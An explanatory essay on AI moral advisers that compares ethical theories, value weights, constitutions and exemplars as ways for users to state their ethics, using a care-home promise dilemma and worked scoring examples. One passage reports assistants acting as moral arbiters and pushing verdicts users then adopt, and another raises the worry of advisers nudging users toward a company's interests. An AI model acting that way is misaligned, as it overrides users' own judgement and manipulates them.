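# What users choose in AI moral advisers: theories, value weights, constitutions or people to emulate

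## What a moral adviser asks its user to choose

An AI moral adviser is software that tells a person what to do about a moral question, or helps them decide. The question may be small (which eggs to buy) or large (whether to report a colleague). *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) groups such software with other AI advisers, such as clinical systems that help doctors diagnose patients and "robo-advisors" that plan people's savings.

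Savings are the closer comparison. A diagnosis is right or wrong whoever asks for it, but a financial plan depends on how much risk the client will bear, so the software has to ask. Moral advice raises a similar problem. People who agree on every fact about eating meat still disagree about whether to eat it, and a designer who wants to serve all of them must either pick a side or let each user say what their own ethics is. Several proposals take the second course. (Others, Lara and Deckers among them, would rather have the software question its user in the manner of Socrates than take settings.)

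### The care-home case

An invented case shows what the user would have to say. A woman looks after her father, who can no longer wash or cook for himself. Years ago she promised him he would never have to leave his home. He remembers the promise and still wants to stay. But his care now takes up her mornings and many of her nights, and her employer has warned her that she will lose her job, her only income, if she keeps missing so much work.

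She has three options:

- **Keep him at home.** She goes on caring for him herself, keeps the promise and very probably loses the job.
- **Move him to a care home.** He gets competent care, she keeps the job, and she breaks the promise.
- **A part-time compromise.** He spends four days a week in the care home and three with her, while she cuts her hours and her pay. She keeps part of the promise and most of the job.

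She may not know what the care home costs or how fast her father's health will decline, and finding out would help her. But she could still be stuck, because she also has to decide how much a promise binds her when keeping it has become such a burden.

### Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu describe software for people in her position. They start from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may throw an empty cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where it should go, and don't have time to find out. Bias can also cause such failures, as when people with sincere egalitarian principles make judgments distorted by racist intuitions.

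The user of their adviser would first supply moral criteria, which can be values, goals or principles. The software would then gather the facts that bear on those criteria, rank the options by how closely each one complies, and return the best option, perhaps with the rest of the ranking. Their own example is a restaurant search. Ordinary apps can already find a place that is close, cheap and decent, and if the user adds "serves no meat from intensive farms" to the criteria, the same process gives moral advice. In the care-home case, the woman might enter "keep my promises" and "stay able to support myself". The software would look up fees, her employer's rules on leave and the likely course of her father's illness, then rank the three options.

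The advice is conditional on the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu write that any output of the form "you ought to do x" could equally take the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do x. The output should also be the same whenever the criteria, facts and request are the same.

Giubilini and Savulescu's reason for taking the criteria from the user goes back to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by the reactions of an imaginary "ideal observer". This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Software cannot gather every fact, so it needs a test of which facts matter morally, and that test is itself a moral standard. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user set it. They think this also respects the user's autonomy, since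 the user remains the judge of what counts as moral.

If the user leaves out a criterion, the software therefore won't look for the facts that bear on it. If the woman forgets to list her father's own wishes, for example, it won't check whether he has changed his mind. As a partial remedy, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people close to the user could share the software, so that their values enter into choices that affect them.

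Their paper contains at least five ways of supplying the criteria:

- The user can state a value outright, such as animal welfare.
- The user can give criteria relative weights. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about how much good an act does, would want advice based on expected utility alone (the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up). Someone else might weigh expected utility against religious criteria.
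- The software can ask what the user finds appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers and work out a set of rules from them.
- The user can pick a ready-made version that an expert has programmed, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principle applies when.
- More advanced software could suggest what "moral paragons or leaders" chose in similar situations.

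Giubilini and Savulescu treat these more or less as options to mix as needed. But the options require quite different things from the user and may not lead to the same advice. The woman may be sure that she cares about her promise but not know how much weight to give it. A Catholic version would take into account the commandment to honour one's parents, whether or not she had it in mind.

Giubilini and Savulescu concede that many people have no moral theory, or none that they consciously endorse. Few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians (followers of Immanuel Kant), and some would not know what the words mean. The two philosophers cite no survey for this, but it seems very likely to be true. The question-asking version avoids the problem, but its rules are the software's interpretation of the user's answers, and the user may not recognise them.

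Giubilini and Savulescu would limit the criteria a user can choose, because software that accepted any criteria would also serve a psychopath. They want a panel of moral experts to install "moral filters" that would, for example, stop the adviser from ever telling anyone to kill or steal. They accept that this makes the adviser unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing might be right, such as when someone would otherwise starve.

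Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the adviser will change its users. Suppose a user asks for utilitarian advice and learns that they should give away half their income. They might decide to give a third instead, or they might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and drop it. Giubilini and Savulescu count such rethinking as a benefit. Ideally, they say, the software would be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader", moving people towards more objective moral codes. This is in tension with advice of the form "if these are your principles", which takes the user's principles as given. Erler and Müller raise a commercial version of the worry, in which a company programs its adviser to nudge users towards whatever benefits the company or its partners, even against the users' ethical commitments.

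### Four units of choice

The "unit of choice" is the kind of thing a user selects to tell the adviser their ethics. The main candidates are a theory, a set of value weights, a constitution and a person. An adviser can also ask the user questions, but it has to store the answers in some form, usually as rules or weights, so questions are not a fifth candidate.

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right. Three of them dominate textbooks:

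- **Utilitarianism** holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, or, in later versions, that best satisfies everyone's preferences.
- **Kantianism** holds that an act is right only if one could will that everybody act that way, and only if it treats other people as ends in themselves and never merely as means.
- **Virtue ethics**, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. It asks what an honest, kind or courageous person would do, and what sort of person one becomes by doing it.

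In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) write each theory as a small file that software can read.

Value weights are numbers that set how much each value on a list counts relative to the others. One popular list, the Schwartz values, comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has ten basic values that people across many cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A person's scores on such a list make up their value profile. Unlike a moral theory, the list describes what people care about rather than what is right. An experimental prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a longer list. It gives a language model a profile of 60 moral values, each scored from 0 (no relevance) to 1 (utmost importance), and tells it to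 judge a dilemma by that profile alone.

A constitution here is a written set of principles that the user picks or writes. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets users choose from a collection of constitutions, such as one for a vegan lifestyle or one for Jewish dietary law. Users also set an adherence level from 1 to 5 for each constitution, which determines how strictly the software applies it. The prototype checks AI agents' plans before the agents act, so it is more a supervisor than an adviser, but an adviser could let users make the same choices.

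The last of the four choices is a moral exemplar, an admired person whose judgment the user wants the adviser to imitate. This is perhaps the most familiar choice, since, as Giubilini and Savulescu point out, everyone has at some time wondered what a certain person would do.

| Unit of choice | What the user sees | What the system stores | What the designer has already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
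| Theory | A menu of named theories | A formal summary of the theory; a few kilobytes in Rautenbach and Keet's design | Which theories are on the menu, and which reading of each |
| Value weights | A list of values with a slider or number for each | A row of numbers, such as the 60 scores in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | Which values are on the list, what each one means, how the numbers combine |
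| Constitution | A library of rule sets, or a blank page | The text, plus an adherence level in Watson and colleagues' prototype | The rules that no constitution can override |
| Person | A list of names, or a box to type one in | Writings, recorded decisions or a description of the person | Which records count, and how to extend them to new situations |

The woman might choose "Kantian" from a menu, or give promise-keeping a high weight and her own livelihood a slightly lower one. She might adopt a written code about duties to family. Or she might name an aunt who nursed both her parents, if the software had any information about the aunt.

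The designer's decisions can matter as much as the user's. Rautenbach and Keet modelled utilitarianism, Kantianism, egoism (the right act is the one that serves the agent's own interest) and divine command theory (the right act is the one God wills), which leaves no suitable option for someone who thinks about morality in terms of character. Watson and colleagues put a "universal ethical floor" under every constitution, much like the filters that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted, and the user cannot lower it.

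The units are not clearly separate, either. A Catholic adviser could store a formal model of Catholic ethics, the text of a catechism or the recorded judgments of a saint, and its user might see the same button in each case.

### Settings in current assistants

Many people already take moral questions to general-purpose assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, describes a pattern of chats in which users asked whether they were doing the right thing and the assistant acted as a moral arbiter on matters such as spending, dating and careers. Some of these chats had more than 200 exchanges. The assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do and did not steer them back to their own values, and users often adopted its verdict as their own standard.

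In late 2026, the personalisation settings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for their assistants include no menu of moral theories, no sliders for weighting values and no list of people to emulate. ChatGPT has personality presets such as Professional, Friendly and Cynical, but OpenAI says that these guide only how ChatGPT communicates and do not change its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the options More, Default and Less.

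The closest thing to a moral setting in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is an empty text box for custom instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* invites users to enter anything they want ChatGPT to consider, up to 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the more expensive plans. Claude is losing most of its preset styles, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, but keeps its account-wide instructions. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* suggests using these instructions for preferred methods, common terms and general communication instructions. Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) presents custom instructions as a way to fit Gemini to the user's style, tone and formatting.

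A user can type a moral commitment into one of these boxes. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", which is a moral commitment for many vegetarians, although Google lists it beside a reminder that the user does not own a car. The woman in the care-home case could likewise write that she keeps her promises, but she would have to think of doing so herself and decide without any prompting what else to include.

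## Choosing an ethical theory

A user who picks "utilitarian" or "Kantian" from a menu tells an adviser a great deal, which matters most in situations nobody foresaw. An adviser that stored the user's opinions one at a time would need an entry on white lies, another on abortion in the first eight weeks, and one for every other issue. Rautenbach and Keet estimate that a reasonably full record could run to gigabytes for each person whose views counted. Storing that much data is easy, but nobody would enter a million opinions. A theory needs no such list, and in principle it gives an answer even in cases the user has never thought about.

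A theory also gives the user reasons for the advice. If an adviser tells the woman in the care-home case to move her father because that would cause the least suffering overall, she can check the claim about suffering and dispute the idea that suffering is all that matters. She could do neither if the adviser only ranked her three options.

Theories also make it harder to cheat. Rautenbach and Keet allow no exceptions to a principle because they think one exception leads to others. If lying is allowed to save a life, people could argue for allowing it to prevent serious harm, or even to spare somebody embarrassment. Not everyone will accept this slippery-slope argument, but a person who has to apply the same principle to her own promises and to other people's will notice sooner when she is making an excuse.

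Users who choose an ethical theory can also rely on experts' work. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what utilitarianism and Kantianism imply and where each goes wrong, and a user busy with a job and a sick parent can use the results.

### How Genet stores a theory

Rautenbach and Keet's design, Genet (short for "general ethical theory"), has three layers. The top layer is a blank form that lists what any theory has to specify. The middle layer contains the base theories, which are copies of the form that an expert has partly filled in for a particular theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantianism. The bottom layer contains personal instances, such as "Mia's Kantianism", in which a particular user has filled in the rest.

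The form has fields for:

- the agent, meaning the person, family or business on whose behalf the software reasons
- the kinds of beings that count morally, with the options human, other animal, nature and "other sentient" (at least one must count)
- whether consequences decide what is right, answered yes or no
- the principles, each of which is a short label such as "lie" or "safetySatisfaction", marked as good or bad and as concerning the agent, others or everyone
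- two percentages for how much a request still counts when the person making it is under the influence of something, one for drink and drugs and one for outside events such as a bereavement

The choice of agent alone can change the outcome. In one of Rautenbach and Keet's examples, a smart home detects domestic violence. It may call the police if its agent is the whole family, but may not if its agent is the abusive husband.

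The user cannot change what the base theory has filled in, except sometimes the list of principles. A utilitarian may remove principles but not add any, so a user who sees no value in love can delete it. A Christian who follows divine command theory may add principles, since denominations have their own extra rules, but may not remove any. A Kantian may do neither, because Kant rejected exceptions.

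Genet has no field for the relative importance of principles, so when two conflict, it can only report the conflict and stop. Rautenbach and Keet mention weights as a possible extension.

### Mia's drink

Mia is an alcoholic with an injury that prevents her from looking after herself, so she has a care robot that reasons on her behalf. One day she gets very drunk and tells the robot to bring her more alcohol. Genet stores theories but does no reasoning, so Rautenbach and Keet work through the arguments that a reasoning program might build from four versions of Mia's ethics.

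If Mia is an egoist, one reason to serve the drink is that having her orders obeyed satisfies her need for esteem. But Rautenbach and Keet suppose that she is 85% drunk and has set her threshold for alcohol at 30%. Her order therefore doesn't count, and the robot may serve the drink but doesn't have to. More alcohol would also damage her body, and egoism counts bodily needs too. Because the good of serving her is optional, the harm outweighs it and the robot refuses. Utilitarianism leads to the same result, since Mia is the only person involved.

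If Mia is a Kantian, the robot gives her the drink. Rautenbach and Keet apply two tests to refusal. The first is whether everybody could act that way. They imagine a universe in which robots always obey their masters, find nothing incoherent in it, and conclude that refusal passes. The second is whether refusing would treat Mia as a mere means. They think it would, because the robot would be putting its own goal of healing her above what she wants, and failing one test is enough to make refusal wrong.

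The Ten Commandments don't mention drunkenness, or following orders in general, so under divine command theory either act is permissible. The robot then does whatever its manufacturer configured, which might be to heal Mia or to obey her, even if the user chose this theory in order to follow God.

The egoist and utilitarian verdicts also depend on how far ahead the robot considers consequences. Rautenbach and Keet give the example of a drunk customer in a bar. Another drink would make her happier tonight and give her a worse hangover tomorrow, but the hangover might persuade her to stop drinking. They leave the time frame to the reasoning software, which means that whoever writes the software chooses it.

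### Would a Kantian accept the Kantian verdict?

The first test probably universalises the wrong act. The robot is considering whether to refuse more drink to a patient who is already drunk, but imagining a world of always-obedient robots tests serving the drink. A world in which carers refuse such patients also seems coherent, so refusal still passes, though not for the reason given.

The verdict depends on the second test, which is weaker. To treat someone merely as a means is to use them for a purpose they don't share. A robot that withholds a drink isn't using Mia for anything, and her health is presumably one of her own goals when she is sober. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant counted drunkenness as a violation of one's duty to oneself.

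The Kantian argument also leaves out Mia's alcohol threshold. The file for her Kantianism sets it at 50%, and she is 85% drunk. Under egoism, the equivalent setting cancelled her order. The omission is odd because Kantians have particular reason to care whether the person making a request is able to reason.

Some Kantians might object to using an AI moral adviser at all. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that Kantian duty requires people to govern themselves by their own reason, and that a user who relies on a device does not do this, even if she entered the values herself. This seems too strict, because a Kantian can ask a friend for advice and still make up her own mind, and she could treat software the same way.

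### What the labels contain

Rautenbach and Keet's utilitarianism has five principles, one for each need in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and fulfilling one's potential. They think psychology has established that meeting these needs satisfies people's preferences. But a preference utilitarian cares about what people actually want. The father in the care-home case wants to stay at home, and that counts whether or not it matches one of Maslow's five needs.

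Their utilitarianism also covers only humans. This would surprise many utilitarians, since the tradition has included concern for animals from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer. The user can't change this because the base theory fixes who counts, so someone who became a utilitarian because of factory farming would get an adviser that gives no direct weight to animals.

In another of Rautenbach and Keet's cases, a smart home discovers that a family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana in a state where it is illegal. Under utilitarianism it reports her to the police, because that is bad for the family but good for public safety, and the public contains more people. This result depends on counting only how many people are better or worse off. A utilitarian would normally also consider how much each person gains or loses, and the public gains very little from one report, while the daughter may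 lose a lot.

Small details in a file can change the theory it encodes. Rautenbach and Keet write that the commandment against killing applies to oneself as well as to others, but in the file they print for a train company, it applies only to others. The coded commandment therefore does not forbid suicide, and a user who chose "divine command theory" from a menu would not learn this from the name.

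With a language model, prose can replace such files, but somebody still has to write it. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system in which one language model plays all the characters in a debate, such as a "consequentialist" and a "virtue ethicist". Each character has a written profile with a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and a list of "forbidden moves". In the test case, a hospital system has 32 ventilators for 58 patients.

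Zohny ran this debate twice with panels of six, replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a lawyer the second time. Both panels chose the same policy, but the four characters who sat on both changed their final positions. Apparently it isn't enough to specify what a consequentialist believes, because the verdict also depends on which arguments the consequentialist has just heard. (With one debate per panel, and a model setting that adds some randomness, chance could explain part of the change.)

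### Do people have a theory to choose?

Theory-centrism is the assumption that a person's moral outlook is, or should be, an ethical theory applied to cases. Rautenbach and Keet, like Giubilini and Savulescu, accept that many people follow no theory consciously, but write that everyone lives "by a certain set of principles, even if they are unaware of it". They suggest that a questionnaire could reveal which theory a person holds.

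Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis that Keet supervised, tried to build one. It describes three tools, each of which assigns the user one of Genet's four theories:

- The first uses 34 statements from existing psychological questionnaires on utilitarianism, egoism and belief in divine authority.
- The second uses 31 short scenarios about values such as care, fairness and loyalty, and converts the answers into a theory by formula.
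- The third presents thought experiments (six or eight, as Seakgwa gives both numbers) and asks the user to pick a principle for each. The principle they pick most often wins.

Participants then rated plain-language descriptions of the four theories and judged seven new scenarios. If a tool had correctly identified a participant's theory, their ratings and judgments should have agreed with it.

Forty people started the study and 20 finished, most of them computer science students at the University of Cape Town. They found the tools easy enough to use, with average scores from 71 to 79 on a 100-point usability scale where anything above 68 is acceptable. But the tools predicted people's judgments poorly. According to Seakgwa's text, the assigned theory was the clear best match to a person's scenario answers in six of 20 cases (the tables give slightly different numbers), compared with about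 five expected from picking among four theories at random.

A study of twenty people can't show much, especially when only three of them used the first tool, nine the second and eight the third. One of its two statistically significant results for the tools is a perfect correlation among three people. Seakgwa calculates that, with groups of eight or nine, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9, which are very rare in psychology. Software bugs also lost some answers, and nobody had tested the new scenarios beforehand. So the problem could be the tools, the scenarios or the idea that people have an ethical theory.

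Across all 20 participants, people who agreed more with the description of utilitarianism did not give more utilitarian answers in the scenarios (the correlation was −0.04). The correlation for Kantian-style duty ethics was just as close to zero, but for divine command theory it was 0.67. This may be because people knowingly accept or reject a religious code, although most of this sample seems to have rejected it. A modest link would probably not show up in a sample of 20, so the near-zero correlations are only suggestive.

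Two of the participants specialised in moral philosophy, and the tools classified both as utilitarians. One described themselves as "probably something like a rule utilitarian who is quite permissive", and the other as holding a mixture of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. Seakgwa reasonably counts both classifications as the closest available. But if specialists don't exactly fit the theories on offer, other people probably won't either.

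### Two kinds of utilitarian leaning

Better evidence comes from a much larger study, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017), which developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that Seakgwa's first tool borrows. Savulescu, who co-wrote the adviser proposal, also co-wrote this study. The researchers asked 960 people online to rate 77 statements and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The final scale has nine statements in two groups.

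The first group measures "impartial beneficence", or concern for everyone's welfare regardless of who they are. One of its statements is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody who needs one. The second group measures acceptance of "instrumental harm", such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

A strict utilitarian accepts both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, because only total welfare matters. Ordinary people often accept one without the other. In a second sample of 282 people, 67 scored high on impartial beneficence and low on instrumental harm, compared with 50 who scored high on both. More empathic people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, though, the two were closely correlated. Either studying utilitarianism leads people to accept both, or utilitarianism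 attracts people who already did.

Kahane and colleagues report a weak positive correlation between the two halves, and people high in impartial beneficence were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The split is still a problem for a menu of theories. Someone might choose "utilitarian" because she wants to do more for strangers, and get an adviser that would also approve of torture in an emergency.

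Kahane and colleagues also explain why asking people which ethical theory they hold is a poor method. The idea of promoting everyone's happiness appeals to people until they see what it demands, and those who endorse it in the abstract don't tend to reject rival principles. In their second sample, scores on the scale had a correlation of only 0.35 with agreement with a full description of utilitarianism. By the formula Seakgwa uses, reliably detecting a correlation that size would take about 60 people per tool.

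Statements about lying and breaking promises formed a separate group, which Kahane and colleagues left out of the scale because few people think it is always wrong to do either. The woman's score would therefore probably be a poor measure of how strongly her promise binds her.

Seakgwa argues that these findings don't undermine Genet. Even if a theory is only one influence on people's judgments, an adviser that offers four theories should suit more people than one that offers a single theory. That may well be true, but nobody has tested it. It is also a weak test, since the more important comparison is with advisers that let users choose something other than a theory, such as value weights, a constitution or a person to emulate.

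### Objections to theories, and some replies

Some philosophers think people shouldn't reason from theories. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought doesn't depend on general principles at all. He argues that the same fact can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if you discover that the lender stole it from a library. Similarly, having made a promise is normally a reason to keep it, but not if somebody forced you to make it.

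The obvious answer is to add the condition to the principle, making it "keep promises that you made freely". Dancy would reply that there is no end to such conditions, and that people recognise new ones without a list. Either way, Genet can't store even the first condition, because its principles are labels of a word or two with no exceptions.

Bernard Williams objected on different grounds in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), arguing that theories use one or two general ideas to dismiss the rest of ethical life as prejudice, when people already have too few ethical ideas. In an earlier essay, he imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

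A daughter who looked up whether her theory let her favour her own father might be making the same mistake. But unlike the husband in Williams's example, she has real doubt about what to do, because she could lose her only income if she keeps her promise, so some thinking seems unavoidable.

Liu and colleagues add an argument from psychology. People's judgments of what is permissible shift with details such as whether a harm involves physical contact. People also give more weight to consequences when they blame and to motives when they praise. Liu and colleagues think this flexibility helps people cope with new situations, and that particularism fits it better than any fixed framework. They say that advisers like Giubilini and Savulescu's are designed as if each user had one stable set of values, and treat any change of emphasis between cases as an error to remove. They add that a user is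 never free of bias, so she can never enter her "true" values.

People probably do vary in this way, as the critique claims, but that doesn't mean they are right to. Many people would be embarrassed to learn that physical contact had swayed their verdict, while separate standards for praise and blame are easier to defend. The critique also applies to weights and constitutions, which are just as fixed as theories once the user has entered them.

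A user might choose a theory because she wants to live up to it, even if it doesn't describe how she already acts. In that case, it doesn't matter that the theory predicts her choices poorly, since an adviser that only told her what she would have done anyway would be useless. Choosing a theory this way probably suits religious ethics best, because a convert can commit to a church's teaching without first measuring her own intuitions. It works less well for someone who likes the sound of utilitarianism but doesn't know what it requires.

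But such a person would soon find out, and could then revise her conduct or her theory, as Giubilini and Savulescu hope. Philosophers call the goal of such revision "reflective equilibrium", a state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together.

Liu and colleagues doubt that it will happen. They expect users to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Their evidence comes from politics and from research on whether people follow AI judgments that conflict with their intuitions. None of it comes from people who chose the adviser's theory themselves.

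Theories have some advantage here because users can learn from the advice they reject. A user who overrules a utilitarian adviser five times, always in favour of her family, has learned that she isn't a utilitarian about her family. To act on that, she has to be able to change theories, but Rautenbach and Keet recommend making this difficult.

### Two theories in the care-home case

Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest for advice, he already knows roughly what that priest will say, so by choosing the priest he has partly chosen the answer. Similarly, the woman in the care-home case might choose "Kantian" because she expects the software to tell her to keep her promise, or "utilitarian" because she hopes it will say she can break it.

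On the classical utilitarian view, the promise has no weight of its own. As Kahane and colleagues explain, a utilitarian normally keeps promises, but only because that usually leads to better results. The software would need forecasts of how unhappy her father would be in the care home, how long he is likely to live and how badly she would suffer from losing her job. The part-time compromise could easily be the best option, because it protects most of her income and leaves him three days a week at home. If moving back and forth distressed him, the care home might be better. Either answer would probably relieve her, but the reasoning might comfort her less, because it counts her father's happiness no more than a stranger's.

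Genet's version of utilitarianism might not reach an answer. Staying at home serves the father's need for belonging, and the job serves his daughter's need for safety, but Genet stores no information about which need matters more. Counting the people on each side, as in the marijuana case, gives a tie of one against one.

Kantian ethics may not require her to keep her promise, even if she expects it to. In Kant's famous example of a wrongful promise, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't, whereas her promise was sincere. If everybody dropped promises whenever they became inconvenient, nobody would rely on promises. But a world in which people reconsider a promise that would take away their livelihood seems quite possible, and we arguably live in one. Kantians also hold that she must not treat herself as a mere means, and Genet's file applies that principle to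 "all", including the agent. She could therefore object to a plan that wears her out for her father's comfort.

A Kantian would object to moving her father without asking him. The best Kantian advice may be a fourth option, which is to tell him how hard the promise has become for her to keep and ask him to release her from it. If he agrees, she can choose the care home or the compromise without breaking her word. If he refuses, Kantians could disagree about what she should do.

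## Setting weights on values

The woman in the care-home case may not know whether she is a Kantian, but she knows she cares about keeping her word and being able to pay her rent. "Loyalty" and "security" are ordinary words, so users can choose among such values without learning any philosophy. They can also choose several, which suits most people better than a single theory. Someone who wants to do more for strangers but rejects torture, a common combination in Kahane and colleagues' samples, could give benevolence a high weight without accepting the rest of utilitarianism.

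Weights can also express differences of degree. Suppose the woman has a sister who agrees with her about every fact and also values both loyalty and security. They could still disagree about where their father should live because one of them cares slightly more about loyalty. Two weights per sister are enough to describe this disagreement, but no menu of theories has an entry for it, and Genet has no field for it.

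### Duties scored with integers

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties and that none of them always takes priority. Ross listed seven: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. He called them "prima facie" duties, meaning that each one binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it.

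Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty is stronger and left this to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty on their side the most important. They wanted a procedure that a computer could follow.

Their first program, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham and counted only pleasure. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be (from 2 to −2) and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, if staying at home is very likely to please the woman's father a great deal, his pleasure adds 1.6 to that option's total. But Anderson and colleagues did not accept the theory behind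 Jeremy, because it could justify killing one person to save five.

A later program of theirs, MedEthEx, deals only with dilemmas in which a competent adult patient has refused treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx gives each option a whole-number score from −2 to +2 on each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. As Rautenbach and Keet put it, this treats duties as coming in degrees.

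The obvious next step would be to give each duty a weight, but Anderson and colleagues say that simple weights can't capture how the duties relate to each other. Two of the cases they used to train the program show why:

- **The antibiotic.** A patient with long-standing religious objections refuses a drug that would almost certainly save his life. The right answer, according to the ethicists they relied on, is to accept his refusal. Accepting does 3 points better than trying again on autonomy, but 4 points worse on each of the other duties. For accepting to win, the weight on autonomy must be more than four-thirds of the other two weights combined.
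- **The chemotherapy.** A man with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Here the right answer is to try again. The options differ by 2 points on every duty, so the weight on autonomy must be less than the other two combined.

No set of weights can meet both conditions. MedEthEx therefore used inductive logic programming to learn a rule from four training cases. Under the rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

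Some sets of weights would fit all four training cases if a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 for autonomy instead of +2. So whether weights can express a moral view depends partly on how somebody scored the options.

MedEthEx balances the duties according to ethicists' verdicts, and the user only describes the case. An adviser with sliders would let the user set that balance.

### The additive rule

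The simplest way to combine weights is to add. An option's score is the sum, over all the values on the list, of each value's weight multiplied by how well the option serves that value:

score = (weight 1 × service to value 1) + (weight 2 × service to value 2) + …

The weights add up to 1, and here the service scores run from 0 to 1. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes the use of this rule in decisions about energy policy and traffic planning. The rule belongs to a family of methods called multi-criteria decision analysis, which analysts use when options differ in several ways that can't be measured in a common unit.

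Suppose the woman picks loyalty and security, where security means her own income and savings. Keeping her father at home serves loyalty very well (0.9) and security badly (0.2). The care home scores 0.3 for loyalty and 0.8 for security. (The part-time compromise can wait, because the additive rule may never select it, whatever the weights.) If she gives loyalty a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, the totals are:

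- home: (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62
- care home: (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.50

The adviser recommends keeping him at home. If she reverses the weights, the care home wins by 0.60 to 0.48.

She doesn't need to know her weights exactly. With these scores, home ranks first whenever loyalty's weight is above 0.5, so it doesn't matter whether the true weight is 0.6 or 0.7. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells civil servants to run this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis, before they trust a ranking. An adviser could run it automatically and warn her when a small change in her weights would change the advice.

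The rule assumes that loyalty and security can be measured on the same scale, which some philosophers deny. It also assumes that the trade-off between any two values doesn't depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, advises analysts to watch for people who won't state a preference because "it depends". If asked how much income she would give up to keep her promise, the woman might well say that it depends on how unhappy her father would be in the care home.

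Analysts can sometimes solve this by redefining the values, for example by counting her father's happiness as part of loyalty. But Pöyhönen says that the assumption often fails in practice and that most analysts never check it.

### Scores and lists

The woman sets the weights, but somebody else decides what is on the list and how well each option serves each value. Either decision can change the advice:

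| Change | Home | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty 0.6, security 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Same weights, but the care home scores 0.6 for loyalty | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights, with security split into "job" and "savings" | 0.43 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the software might have raised the care home's loyalty score because she plans to visit every day. Her weights haven't changed, but she now gets the opposite advice. The Government Analysis Function wants experts to assess how well each option performs, from objective evidence where possible, and decision-makers to supply only preferences. That division makes sense for a factual question, such as how many calls a control room can handle in an hour. But whether a daughter who visits every day has been loyal is a moral question, so software that sets the loyalty score makes part of her decision for her.

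The last two rows differ only in the list of values. With equal weights on loyalty and security, the options tie. If the designer replaces security with "job" and "savings", gives each the scores that security had, and keeps all the weights equal, the care home wins easily. A careful user could prevent this by giving the two new values weights of 0.25 each, so that together they count as much as loyalty.

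Experiments suggest that splitting a value into parts changes how much weight many people give it. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives divided into three to six parts. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were presented in more detail. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest that this happens because people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

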